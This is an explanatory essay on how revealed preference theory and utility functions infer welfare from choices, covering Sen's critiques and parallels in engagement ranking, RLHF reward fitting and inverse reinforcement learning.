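# Why choices and utility functions are an imperfect measure of what benefits people

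## From choice to preference to welfare: the standard model

To judge whether a policy or a price change makes people better off, economists usually look at what people choose rather than asking them. They infer people's preferences from those choices and count it as a benefit when people get more of what they prefer. A utility function represents these preferences by giving higher numbers to preferred options, so that economists can calculate with them. Designers of social media feeds and chatbots reason in much the same way, using clicks and ratings instead of purchases. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo calls working out how preference, choice and welfare (how well a person's life goes for that person) connect arguably the central project of welfare economics. That project is unfinished. People choose by mistake or out of habit, and sometimes they want things that do them no good,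 so a measure based on choices can go up while the people it describes are worse off.

The model behind the practice is precise, and most objections to it aim at one particular step.

### Preferences and the numbers attached to them

In this model, a preference is one person's comparison of two options, which may be jobs, medical treatments or bundles of groceries. The notation $x \succeq y$ means that the person ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$. If $y \succeq x$ also holds, the person is indifferent between the two; otherwise the person strictly prefers $x$, written $x \succ y$.

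Economists then impose two conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them, which rules out being unable to compare them. Transitivity requires that a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) includes both conditions in its definition of a preference relation, as is standard.

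Given these conditions and a finite list of options, a utility function always exists and is easy to construct. Each option's score can be the number of options on the list, itself included, that the person ranks no higher than it. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water gives tea 3, coffee 2 and water 1. Transitivity ensures that every option ranked no higher than coffee is also ranked no higher than tea, so tea cannot get the lower score. Completeness is needed because numerical scores can always be compared, so they cannot represent options that the person is unable to compare. With infinitely many options, such as every possible quantity of bread and milk, the proof needs a further condition, continuity (roughly, that a tiny change in an option never makes the ranking jump). The economist Gérard Debreu worked out that case in 1954.

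The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show only the order of the drinker's preferences. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would represent the same drinker equally well, so neither set measures how much better tea is. Economists call this ordinal utility. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, the American economist Paul Samuelson (1970) explained it as a record of whether a person is better or worse off, but not by how much.

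Utility numbers can represent strength of preference only once risk is introduced. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's ranking of lotteries meets a few extra conditions, one can choose the numbers so that the person ranks every lottery by its expected utility, $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$, the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the drinker is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. If tea is assigned 1 and water 0, coffee must be 0.7. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative size of the gaps is fixed, so the gap between water and coffee is seven thirds of the gap between coffee and tea on any such scale. These gaps represent strength of preference only in the limited sense that they describe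 which risks a person will take for which outcomes, and they can't be used to compare one person's strength of preference with another's.

### Samuelson and the attempt to start from choice

The economists who founded the theory of consumer choice in the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons, treated utility as a quantity of pleasure or pain. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* traces how their successors moved away from this view because nobody could observe the quantity. In the 1930s and 1940s, economists kept the idea that consumers maximise utility, but reduced utility to a ranking of options and no longer tied it to feelings.

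Samuelson, then a graduate student at Harvard, thought the retreat was incomplete. In the 1938 paper that launched revealed preference theory, he complained that even the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". He worried that the theory was circular. As he recalled, economists would insist that people maximise their satisfaction and, when asked what satisfaction was, reply that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. The theory then amounts to the claim that people do what they do. Samuelson wanted a claim about prices and quantities that two shopping receipts could refute.

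The idea is that if a shopper buys bundle $x$ when bundle $y$ cost no more, the shopper could have had $y$ and passed it up. Economists then say that $x$ is revealed preferred to $y$. The weak axiom of revealed preference, in the wording of Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, demands that if $x$ is revealed preferred to $y$, then $y$ should not at some other time be revealed preferred to $x$. In symbols, let $p^t$ be the list of prices on occasion $t$, $x^t$ the bundle the shopper buys, and $p \cdot x$ the cost of bundle $x$ at prices $p$. For two different bundles,

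$$p^1 \cdot x^1 \ge p^1 \cdot x^2 \quad\text{implies}\quad p^2 \cdot x^2 < p^2 \cdot x^1.$$

If the shopper could have afforded the second bundle when buying the first, then the shopper must have been unable to afford the first when buying the second.

Here is a shopper who breaks the rule. There are two goods, bread and milk, and (2,4) means two loaves and four litres.

| Prices (bread, milk) | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) | Shopper buys |
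|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 10 | 8 | (2,4) |
| (2,1) | 8 | 10 | (4,2) |

On each trip the shopper pays 10 for one bundle and turns down the other at 8. The first trip reveals a preference for (2,4) over (4,2), and the second reveals the reverse. No utility function on which more is better can fit both. On the first trip the shopper could have spent the same 10 on (6,2), and on the second trip on (2,6), so such a function $U$ would have to satisfy

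$$U(2,4) \ge U(6,2) > U(4,2) \ge U(2,6) > U(2,4),$$

which puts $U(2,4)$ above itself.

Checking bundles two at a time can miss a longer loop, in which a shopper reveals a preference for $x$ over $y$, for $y$ over $z$, and for $z$ over $x$. Samuelson conjectured that if a person's choices contain no loops of any length, they maximise some utility function. He could not prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and left the material out of the published paper. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, and the condition became known as the strong axiom. Both assumed that one can observe a person's whole demand function, meaning what the person would buy at every combination of prices and income, but nobody has such data. In 1967 Sydney Afriat started instead from a finite list of purchases, which researchers do have. In 1982 Hal Varian gave Afriat's condition its present name, the generalised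 axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and provided a fast algorithm for checking it.

To state GARP, write $x^t\,R\,y$ if $p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot y$ (the shopper could afford $y$ and bought $x^t$) and $x^t\,P\,y$ if $p^t \cdot x^t > p^t \cdot y$ (the shopper could afford $y$ with money to spare). The data satisfy GARP if they contain no chain

$$x^{t_1}\,R\,x^{t_2}\,R\,\cdots\,R\,x^{t_K} \quad\text{with}\quad x^{t_K}\,P\,x^{t_1}.$$

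Under GARP, if a series of revealed preferences leads from one bundle to another, the shopper must never have bought the last bundle when the first was strictly cheaper. GARP is slightly more lenient than the strong axiom, because it allows a shopper who is indifferent between two bundles to buy one on Monday and the other on Tuesday at the same prices. The bread and milk shopper still violates GARP, because each bundle stands in relation $P$ to the other.

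Afriat's theorem says that a list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it, in the sense that each purchase has at least as much utility as anything else the shopper could afford. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.) The proof works through a set of inequalities. It looks for a utility level $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$, interpretable as the utility of one more unit of money, for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases

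$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

A computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist. If they do, they give a utility function in which the utility of any bundle $x$ is the smallest of the values $u^t + \lambda^t p^t \cdot (x - x^t)$. For the inconsistent shopper, the inequalities are $u^2 \le u^1 - 2\lambda^1$ and $u^1 \le u^2 - 2\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda^1 + \lambda^2)$, which no positive $\lambda^1$ and $\lambda^2$ satisfy.

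The theorem is impressive, but it is easy to read too much into it. First, the test assumes that people always want a bit more of something. Without that assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, every conceivable set of purchases fits a constant utility function, that of a consumer who is indifferent between everything. Second, passing the test shows only that *some* utility function fits, and usually a great many do. Suppose the shopper had bought the cheaper bundle each time, (4,2) at prices (1,2) and (2,4) at prices (2,1). Each purchase costs 8 and the alternative costs 10, so if the shopper had only 8 to spend, they could not have afforded the other bundle on either trip. The data pass the test, and Afriat's construction will produce one utility function that ranks (4,2) higher and another that ranks (2,4) higher. In *Empirical Welfare Economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2022)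 find that past purchases alone typically support only a highly incomplete welfare ranking, even assuming that more is better and that people like mixtures.

Failing the test doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is confused. The bread and milk shopper, for example, might be a couple with different preferences who take turns shopping. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that household spending data are often inconsistent with the model when researchers treat the household as a single consumer, which has led the field towards models in which members have separate preferences and bargain with each other.

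Samuelson did not get rid of utility, and by one account this was never quite his aim. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues from the early papers that Samuelson had settled on ordinal utility by about the middle of 1938, and that the picture of a young behaviourist bent on abolishing the concept is misleading. His programme established that consistent choice and the maximisation of an ordinal utility function place the same restrictions on demand. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer drew a radical conclusion from this equivalence, writing in 2008 that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, replies that this misdescribes the practice of economists, who treat preferences as states of mind that lead to choices only in combination with beliefs.

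The dispute matters for welfare. If "she got more utility" only means "she chose it", then without a further assumption linking choice to welfare, it gives no reason to think she is better off.

### From a ranking to an amount of benefit

Economists usually also assume that people are better off with options they rank higher. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off, and with this assumption the axioms sometimes make that possible. If a shopper can still afford the old bundle after the change but buys a different one, the shopper is no worse off by their own ranking. If the shopper could have afforded the new bundle before the change but did not buy it, the shopper is no better off. In the remaining cases, the two purchases are not enough to determine whether the shopper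 gained or lost.

Governments and firms want amounts as well as directions, and for that economists turn to money. A person's willingness to pay for something is the largest sum they could hand over for it without ending up lower in their own ranking. Consumer surplus is willingness to pay minus the price, added up over everything the person buys. Take a concertgoer who would pay up to £10 for a first ticket this season, £7 for a second and £4 for a third. At £5 a ticket the concertgoer buys two, for a surplus of £5 + £2 = £7. If the price falls to £3 the concertgoer buys three, for a surplus of £7 + £4 + £1 = £12. The price cut is therefore worth £5 to this person: £4 saved on tickets they would have bought anyway, and £1 on the extra one. For a good that comes in continuous quantities, the surplus is the area under the demand curve and above the price,

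$$CS = \int_0^{q} \big(D^{-1}(z) - p\big)\,dz,$$

where $q$ is the quantity the person buys, $p$ the price and $D^{-1}(z)$ what the person would pay for the $z$-th unit. The area is an exact measure only if having more or less money left over would not change what the person is willing to pay for the good. For concert tickets that is a fair approximation, and for housing it is not.

So a ranking without amounts now yields sums of money, which an analyst can add up across people. Under a common standard named after the economist Nicholas Kaldor, a policy is acceptable if those who gain could compensate those who lose, even if they never do. Chambers and Echenique work out when data on purchases can rule out that such compensation is possible. However, pounds are not units of welfare. Someone with ten times the income can outbid a poorer person for a treatment that the poorer person needs far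 more, and an analyst who counts every pound equally will favour giving it to the higher bidder.

### Clicks and ratings

A social media company that ranks posts by engagement (clicks, likes, replies, time spent) makes the same kind of inference with different data. In a typical design, software predicts for each candidate post how likely the user is to click on it, like it or reply to it, multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has picked, and adds up the results:

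$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \Pr(\text{action } k \mid \text{user, post}).$$

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. The score serves as a utility function, with attention in place of money.

Chatbot developers come closer still to the textbook. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward function $r$ to these picks, commonly on the assumption that

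$$\Pr(\text{rater picks } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

and train the chatbot to produce answers with high reward. Differences in $r$ do mean something here. A gap of 1 corresponds to raters picking the better answer about 73% of the time. That measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, which is not obviously the same as how much good it does them. The developers also tend to pool the picks of many raters as if they came from one person, much as economists did with households.

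Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives this kind of training its own chapter, including tests drawn from revealed preference theory, and contrasts how economists and engineers work. Economists put most of their effort into working out what the objective is and then derive the best course of action from it, while engineers typically take the objective as given and look for the course of action that maximises it. A wrong estimate of what people want does limited damage in a demand study that nobody acts on, but in a feed or a chatbot the whole system is built to maximise that estimate.

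### Why economists liked it, and what it assumes

The choice-based approach is attractive partly because economists can observe what people buy but not what they prefer. Hands quotes the standard graduate textbook, by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, which recommends the approach because it makes assumptions about "objects that are directly observable". Researchers no longer had to measure pleasure, which nobody had managed to do. Nor did officials have to decide what was good for other people, since each person's own choices settled it. Samuelson thought this last point grew more important as societies became rich and groups within them set out to live in their own way; what they needed from economics was "the notion of giving people what they want". That is a serious argument, and anyone who proposes to override people's choices for their own good needs to answer it.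 The claim about observation is weaker. Hands finds that economists kept changing the theory to make it more empirical but never agreed on what its empirical content was. In any case, they could observe only people's choices, not their welfare.

Laid out in full, the inference from what people choose to what benefits them needs five premises:

1. **Choice reveals preference.** A person who picks one option when another was available ranks the first at least as high.
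2. **Preferences are complete.** For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
3. **Preferences are consistent across contexts.** They are transitive, and they do not depend on which other options are on offer or on how someone presents them.
4. **Preferences are stable, and independent of what is being evaluated.** They last long enough to serve as a yardstick, and the policy, product or feed under assessment does not itself change them.
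5. **Satisfying preferences benefits the person.**

The last premise is the preference-satisfaction view, which holds that people are better off exactly to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) notes that philosophers and welfare economists often rely on this view and often assume that choices are a reliable guide to preferences.

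Purchase data can test only some of these premises, and only in combination. The bread and milk shopper may have picked the wrong bundle on one trip (a failure of the first premise), responded to how the shop laid out its shelves (the third), or come to like milk less between the two trips (the fourth), and the receipts would look the same in every case. The data mostly cannot test the second premise, because a shopper who cannot compare two bundles still has to leave with something. They cannot test the fifth at all, because a person could satisfy GARP for a lifetime and regret every purchase. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher who became the model's best-known critic, began the criticism in 1973 by challenging the first premise.

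## Why choices alone do not identify preferences

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, questioned how much an observer can infer from a choice, without denying that people have preferences or that their choices often reflect them. Samuelson had presented revealed preference as a way to remove the last traces of utility from the theory of demand. For anyone concerned with welfare, Sen thought, the approach is interesting for nearly the opposite reason. Its rationale lies in an "assumption of revelation" (quoted in Silva-Leander, 2011, *Revealed Meta-Preferences*), meaning that economists study choices because they take them as evidence of how people rank their options.

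Sen objects that people do not always act on their own ranking of outcomes. They also follow moral rules and social norms, and can behave "as if they are maximizing a different welfare function" from their own. One of Sen's cases is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with illustrative numbers. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both keep silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves six. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose each suspect wants only to spend as little time in prison as possible. Confessing is then better for each whatever the other does (0 years instead of 1, or 6 instead of 10), so both confess and serve six years. Now suppose they have the same wishes but follow a rule against informing on friends. Both stay silent and serve one year, which each prefers to six. An economist who assumed that these choices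 reveal the suspects' preferences would have to conclude that a suspect who expects the other to stay silent would rather spend a year in prison than go free.

The suspects may prefer loyalty to freedom, as the economist can answer, or they may be following the rule in spite of their preferences. Their silence is consistent with both. Silva-Leander formalises this by giving each person two rankings, one based on their own utility and one on reasoned principle. Under Silva-Leander's assumptions, choosing $x$ over $y$ shows only that at least one of the rankings favours $x$, and the observer cannot tell which.

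### The last apple

The axioms of revealed preference are used to check whether choices are consistent with each other, without considering the motives behind them. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called this idea "essentially confused", arguing that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to aims, values or norms outside the choices.

The best-known example concerns a dinner guest and a basket of fruit. Let $x$ stand for taking nothing, $y$ for taking an apple and $z$ for taking a second, equally nice apple instead. Write $C(S)$ for what the guest chooses from a menu $S$, meaning the set of options on offer. When the basket holds one apple, the guest politely leaves it. When it holds two, the guest takes one:

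$$C(\{x,y\}) = \{x\}, \qquad C(\{x,y,z\}) = \{y\}.$$

These choices violate a condition known as contraction consistency, Chernoff's condition or property α. It requires that if a person chooses an option from a large menu, and that option is still there when the menu shrinks, the person chooses it from the smaller menu too. In symbols, for menus $S \subseteq T$,

$$y \in C(T) \text{ and } y \in S \quad\text{imply}\quad y \in C(S).$$

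Someone who picks the apple from an apple, a pear and an orange should not switch to the pear just because the orange is no longer available. Baccelli (2013) observes in *Le comportement et le concept de choix* that this is the weakest of the classical conditions on choice, and it seems almost impossible to object to. The guest violates it by choosing $y$ from the larger menu but turning it down in the smaller one.

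Sen showed that some preference relation can account for a person's choices exactly when they satisfy both α and an expansion condition, γ, a result that *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) takes as its starting point. Condition γ requires that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined. Because the guest's choices violate α, no ranking of the three options fits them.

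Yet there is nothing irrational about the guest, who likes apples but does not want to take the last one. These wishes conflict only when the basket holds a single apple, and then the guest puts manners first. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) set out Sen's reasoning in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. The guest's choices among fruits violate the condition, but they make perfect sense once we know that the guest cares about manners as well as fruit. The condition's appeal as a test of rationality therefore depends on what we know about the guest's aims.

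Violations of α can be systematic. Baccelli, building on a variation of Sen's, describes a cake lover who always takes the slice just below the largest. If the slices are numbered from smallest to largest, the cake lover takes slice 1 from slices 1 and 2, slice 2 from slices 1 to 3, and slice 3 from slices 1 to 4, violating α each time a larger slice is added. An observer who knew the rule could predict each of these choices.

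Baccelli also imagines that the polite guest has a twin who makes the same choices and starts with the same beliefs but doesn't care about manners. The twin's choices are incoherent, because nothing the twin cares about changes when the second apple is added. Since the two make identical choices, no test of those choices alone could distinguish the coherent guest from the incoherent twin. This version of Sen's point is probably the hardest to rebut.

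Motives other than manners also produce such patterns. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that people can care about how a choice is made, including who makes it. In his example, which Baccelli retells, a reader under an authoritarian regime buys the official newspaper while a dissident one is also on sale. When the regime closes the dissident paper, the reader stops reading newspapers altogether. The official paper is no worse than before, but the reader refuses to let the government choose for them.

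### When the menu is evidence

In another of Sen's examples, the extra option changes what the chooser knows. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. This also violates contraction consistency, because the person chooses to stay at home from the larger menu but not from the smaller one.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the case by separating what the guest chooses from what the guest cares about. The guest chooses among tea, cocaine and staying at home, but cares about whether the tea comes with respectable company. In their account, the guest ranks tea in a drug-free house first, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine last. If the first three outcomes have values of 1, 0 and −2, a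 guest who is 90% sure that the house is drug-free expects $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.7$ from accepting tea, which is better than the 0 from staying at home. The offer of cocaine shows that the house is not drug-free, which lowers the value of accepting tea to −2, so the guest stays at home even though their ranking of outcomes has not changed.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave an earlier example of this kind in a 1957 book. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves frog's legs and snails. The diner wants neither of these, but takes them as a sign that the kitchen can be trusted with a steak. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish such cases from the apple example. The menu only supplies evidence about the steak, and one can describe a good steak without mentioning it, whereas describing something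 as "the last apple" requires mentioning what else is in the basket.

Baccelli objects that the tea case depends on the order of events. If the acquaintance first offers both tea and cocaine, and on a later day only tea, the guest will stay at home both times, since the acquaintance's cocaine use is presumably still a reason to stay away. The violation disappears once the guest has learned everything that can be inferred from the menus. This defends the formal condition rather well, but it is less help to an economist with a list of somebody's past choices, because the list does not record what the person knew on each occasion.

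### Mistaken beliefs and missing rankings

If preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs, as Hausman holds, nobody can infer a preference from a choice without assuming something about what the chooser believed. Suppose a diner with a nut allergy misreads the menu and orders a soup that contains nuts instead of the salad. Given that the diner wants to stay well, the order is good evidence that they believed the soup had no nuts. But a diner who knew about the nuts and liked them would have ordered the same thing. An observer who sees only the order, and assumes that people know what they are ordering, will conclude that the diner likes nuts.

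The problem is not confined to outright mistakes. Suppose a person judges each option $c$ by its expected utility, $\sum_s p(s)\,u(c,s)$, where $p(s)$ is the probability the person gives to state $s$ of the world and $u(c,s)$ is how good $c$ would be in that state. Choose any other probabilities $q(s)$, none of them zero, and define

$$v(c,s) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(c,s).$$

Then $\sum_s q(s)\,v(c,s) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(c,s)$ for every option, so a person with beliefs $q$ and utilities $v$ makes the same choices as one with beliefs $p$ and utilities $u$. A commuter who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely and mildly dislike getting wet, or think rain is unlikely and hate getting wet.

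Economists can answer this with a 1954 proof by the statistician Leonard Savage that choices among a sufficiently rich set of bets can reveal both a person's probabilities and their utilities. The proof needs several conditions, and the natural reading of those probabilities as the person's beliefs also requires assuming that a given prize is worth the same to the person in every state of the world. This assumption excludes the rescaling above. It is reasonable enough for small sums of money but less reasonable for an umbrella or health insurance, and the choices themselves cannot confirm it. Shoppers' receipts also don't contain anything like the variety of bets the theorem requires.

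People sometimes choose without having a preference. Sen's 1997 article describes choice as inescapable in the sense that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. For example, a person offered two jobs has to answer by Friday and takes the one in Leeds. The choice doesn't show whether they strictly preferred Leeds, were indifferent and tossed a coin, or couldn't rank the jobs at all. Border (2020), in *Preference and Rational Choice*, distinguishes the last two by treating indifference as a felt relation between two things, whereas someone who can't rank them may have no feelings that relate them.

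Sen proposes to describe choice in a way that allows for this. In the summary by Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, an option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. The two coincide when a person can rank every pair of options. Otherwise a reasonable person may pick a maximal option that is not optimal. So the most an observer can infer from the acceptance, even granting that the person was well informed and acted on their own preferences, is that the other job was not strictly better:

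$$\text{choosing } x \text{ over } y \quad\text{shows}\quad \text{not } (y \succ x).$$

To infer $x \succeq y$ from a person's choice of $x$ over $y$, an observer has to assume that the person's preferences are complete.

### Goals and decision procedures in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have met the same problem while trying to build systems that infer what people want by watching them. This task is called inverse reinforcement learning because it starts with behaviour and looks for the reward function, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high score.

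Since people obviously make mistakes, the usual models allow for some noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify the most common one as the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of choosing option $c$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c')]\big)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of $c$ and the sum runs over everything on the menu. With $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the best option more and more reliably. The formula that chatbot developers fit to raters' picks is the special case with two answers and $\beta = 1$. Only the product of $\beta$ and $U$ affects behaviour, so doubling every utility and halving $\beta$ changes nothing. A person who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly looks the same as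 one who cares little and chooses with care.

The rule also implies that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. The dinner guest's choices violate this condition. Suppose a machine watches the guest at equal numbers of one-apple and two-apple dinners and fits the Boltzmann rule to the guest's choices. Set $\beta = 1$, give taking nothing a utility of 0 and each apple a utility of $a$, and write $w = e^{a}$. The model gives a probability of $1/(1+w)$ to the guest taking nothing when there is one apple, and $2w/(1+2w)$ to the guest taking an apple when there are two. The product of these probabilities is greatest at $w = 1/\sqrt{2}$, which makes $a$ about −0.35. So the best-fitting model implies that the guest mildly dislikes apples. It also gives what the guest always does a probability of only 59% at either kind of dinner. A careful modeller would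 see from this poor fit that something was missing, but could not tell from the fit alone what it was.

The Boltzmann rule treats errors as random noise, which is the wrong model for errors that always point the same way. Under this rule, a person who makes the same mistake every day will look like a person who wants the result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they go about getting it, so the obvious remedy of inferring both together needs more than behavioural data.

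They call the decision procedure a planner. It takes a reward function $R$ and turns it into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. An observer sees the policy and wants to recover the planner and the reward function. Here are two ways to explain someone who always picks tea over coffee:

$$\begin{aligned}
R(\text{tea}) = 1,\quad R(\text{coffee}) = 0,\quad \text{pick the highest reward} &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{tea}\\
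R(\text{tea}) = -1,\quad R(\text{coffee}) = 0,\quad \text{pick the lowest reward} &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{tea}
\end{aligned}$$

The tea drinker may love tea and choose well, or hate tea and choose as badly as possible. Or the person may want nothing in particular and follow a procedure that outputs "tea" regardless. In fact, every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, since one can always posit a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the observed behaviour. More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

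Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we cannot identify the right explanation of a person's behaviour by choosing the simplest one that fits, as scientists often do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be used to generate it, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some silly explanations come very close to this minimum. One of them awards a point for each action the person actually takes and adds a planner that always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, which implies that the person never makes a mistake. Any sensible explanation can also be turned into its opposite by putting one minus sign on the rewards and another on the planner, which adds very little to the program's length.

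The explanation that most of us would endorse is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify all the ways in which people go wrong, and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect should be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim about length is a conjecture, which they support with examples, and their formal results hold only for what they call reasonable programming languages. Still, reversing both a person's preferences and the way they act on them gives an explanation that fits the same choices and is about as simple, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact reverse.

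People can still sometimes tell what others want. They judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. They call these normative assumptions and stress that observation alone cannot supply them.

Much of the other work in the field can be read as a search for true assumptions that are strong enough to identify preferences. If people always choose optimally, watching them in a wide enough range of environments determines their reward function, except for its zero point and unit. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that if people follow a version of the Boltzmann rule with known noise, observing them in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience, determines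 their rewards up to a constant. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred these together with the preferences. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the biases from data, but they had to assume either that people are close to optimal or that the researcher already knows what people want in some of the tasks.

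Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a list of known biases will ever be complete, and note that learning biases without any restriction brings back the original problem. They prefer to assume that people make good use of limited time and brainpower, so many apparent errors are sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered that idea and found it extremely difficult to apply. They also argue that it falsely assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. All of these methods add information about the chooser that is not in the choices, which Sen had said was necessary.

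### Redescribing the options

Defenders of the standard model have a good reply to the apple example. They say Sen described the options badly. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple when there is another, so a guest can consistently rank taking nothing above the first and below the second.

Bossert and Suzumura formalize this. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that one must not take from it. The dinner guest's list has one entry, which forbids taking $y$ from $\{x,y\}$. A person's choices are rational, given the norm, if some preference relation ranks each chosen option at least as high as every permitted alternative. The guest's choices meet this condition, and the theory gets the guest's tastes right. The choice at the one-apple dinner shows nothing about whether the guest likes apples, since only one option was permitted,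 but the choice at the two-apple dinner shows that the guest does. Bossert and Suzumura conclude that Sen's criticism and the standard approach can coexist peacefully.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues have a technical complaint and a deeper one. The technical complaint is that people do not always obey norms. A guest who adores mangoes and has not eaten one for five years might take the last mango but leave the last pear. Their own, more flexible theory treats taking an option from one menu and taking it from another as separate options only if the two acts differ in a way that matters to the chooser.

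Whether choices count as inconsistent therefore depends on how finely we distinguish options. If the menu is never part of the option, we get the standard theory, and the polite guest is inconsistent. If the menu is always part of the option, "an apple from a basket of two" and "an apple from a basket of three" are different things, and no option ever appears on more than one menu. Consistency conditions compare how a person treats the same option on different menus, so violating them becomes logically impossible. Even the shopper who bought the more expensive of two bundles of bread and milk on both trips becomes rational, because bread and milk at Monday's prices are not the same goods as bread and milk at Tuesday's.

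A theory that lets preferences change with every menu makes no predictions, because no behaviour could contradict it. It also cannot measure benefit, because a person's choice from one menu would not show how they would rank the same things on another. An economist could not use last year's purchases to judge whether this year's prices had left someone better off.

Choices can contradict a theory that specifies which norms people follow. Suppose the only norm at dinner is not to take the last piece of any kind of fruit. A guest who takes an apple when there are three but takes nothing when there are two has contradicted the theory. A theorist could explain this by adding a norm about the last two apples, and could keep adding norms to explain further choices. Other evidence prevents this, such as asking the guest or checking whether the guest takes the last apple when alone. Bhattacharyya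 and colleagues describe the general situation as a joint test. When choices violate a condition, either the person is inconsistent or the economist has left out something the person cares about, and the choices do not show which.

Baccelli argues that Sen's examples are weaker evidence against contraction consistency than they seem, because in each one the choices satisfy the condition under a natural redescription of the options. Perhaps every coherent chooser satisfies it under some description. But as Sen pointed out, the theorist must already know something about the person's preferences to find the right description, and the choices were meant to reveal those preferences.

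### Whether economics needs more than choices

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Gul and Pesendorfer equate utility maximisation with choice and argue that economic models make predictions about choices and prices, but not about the mind. On their view, evidence about what goes on in people's heads therefore cannot refute the models. This argument has some merit, because all of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations of the tea drinker predict the same orders, and a café deciding how much tea to buy does not need to know which is true.

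Choices are harder to predict when people learn something new. Suppose the restaurant adds an allergy warning to its menu. The diner's past orders suggest that they will keep ordering the soup, but anyone who knows that they were avoiding nuts and had misread the menu will predict a switch to the salad. This is one reason to side with Hausman, who holds that economists need more than a notion of preference defined by choice alone. The case is stronger still for welfare, because explanations that predict exactly the same tea drinking have completely different implications for whether the drinker is getting what they want.

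Later defenders of revealed preference theory, known as neo-Samuelsonians, are more moderate. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, reports that they accept that motives and mental processes exist. They deny only that the theory assumes these away, so they consider Sen's criticism harmless. Hédoin finds that this reply partly succeeds, because Sen's objections do limited harm to the theory in the study of consumer choice and markets. The objections remain strong elsewhere, which matters because some proponents want to apply the theory to nearly everything. In particular, Hédoin argues that the modern theory can hardly accommodate incomplete preferences or the idea that a person can act at more than one level of agency.

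The first premise, that choices reveal preferences, becomes true almost by definition if we count whatever moves a person to act as one of their preferences. The polite guest then prefers to leave the last apple, and the silent suspects prefer loyalty. Silva-Leander, following the economist John Harsanyi, warns that a preference in this wide sense is little more than a description of behaviour and loses its normative content. The guest satisfies such a preference by leaving the apple, but may still be hungry.

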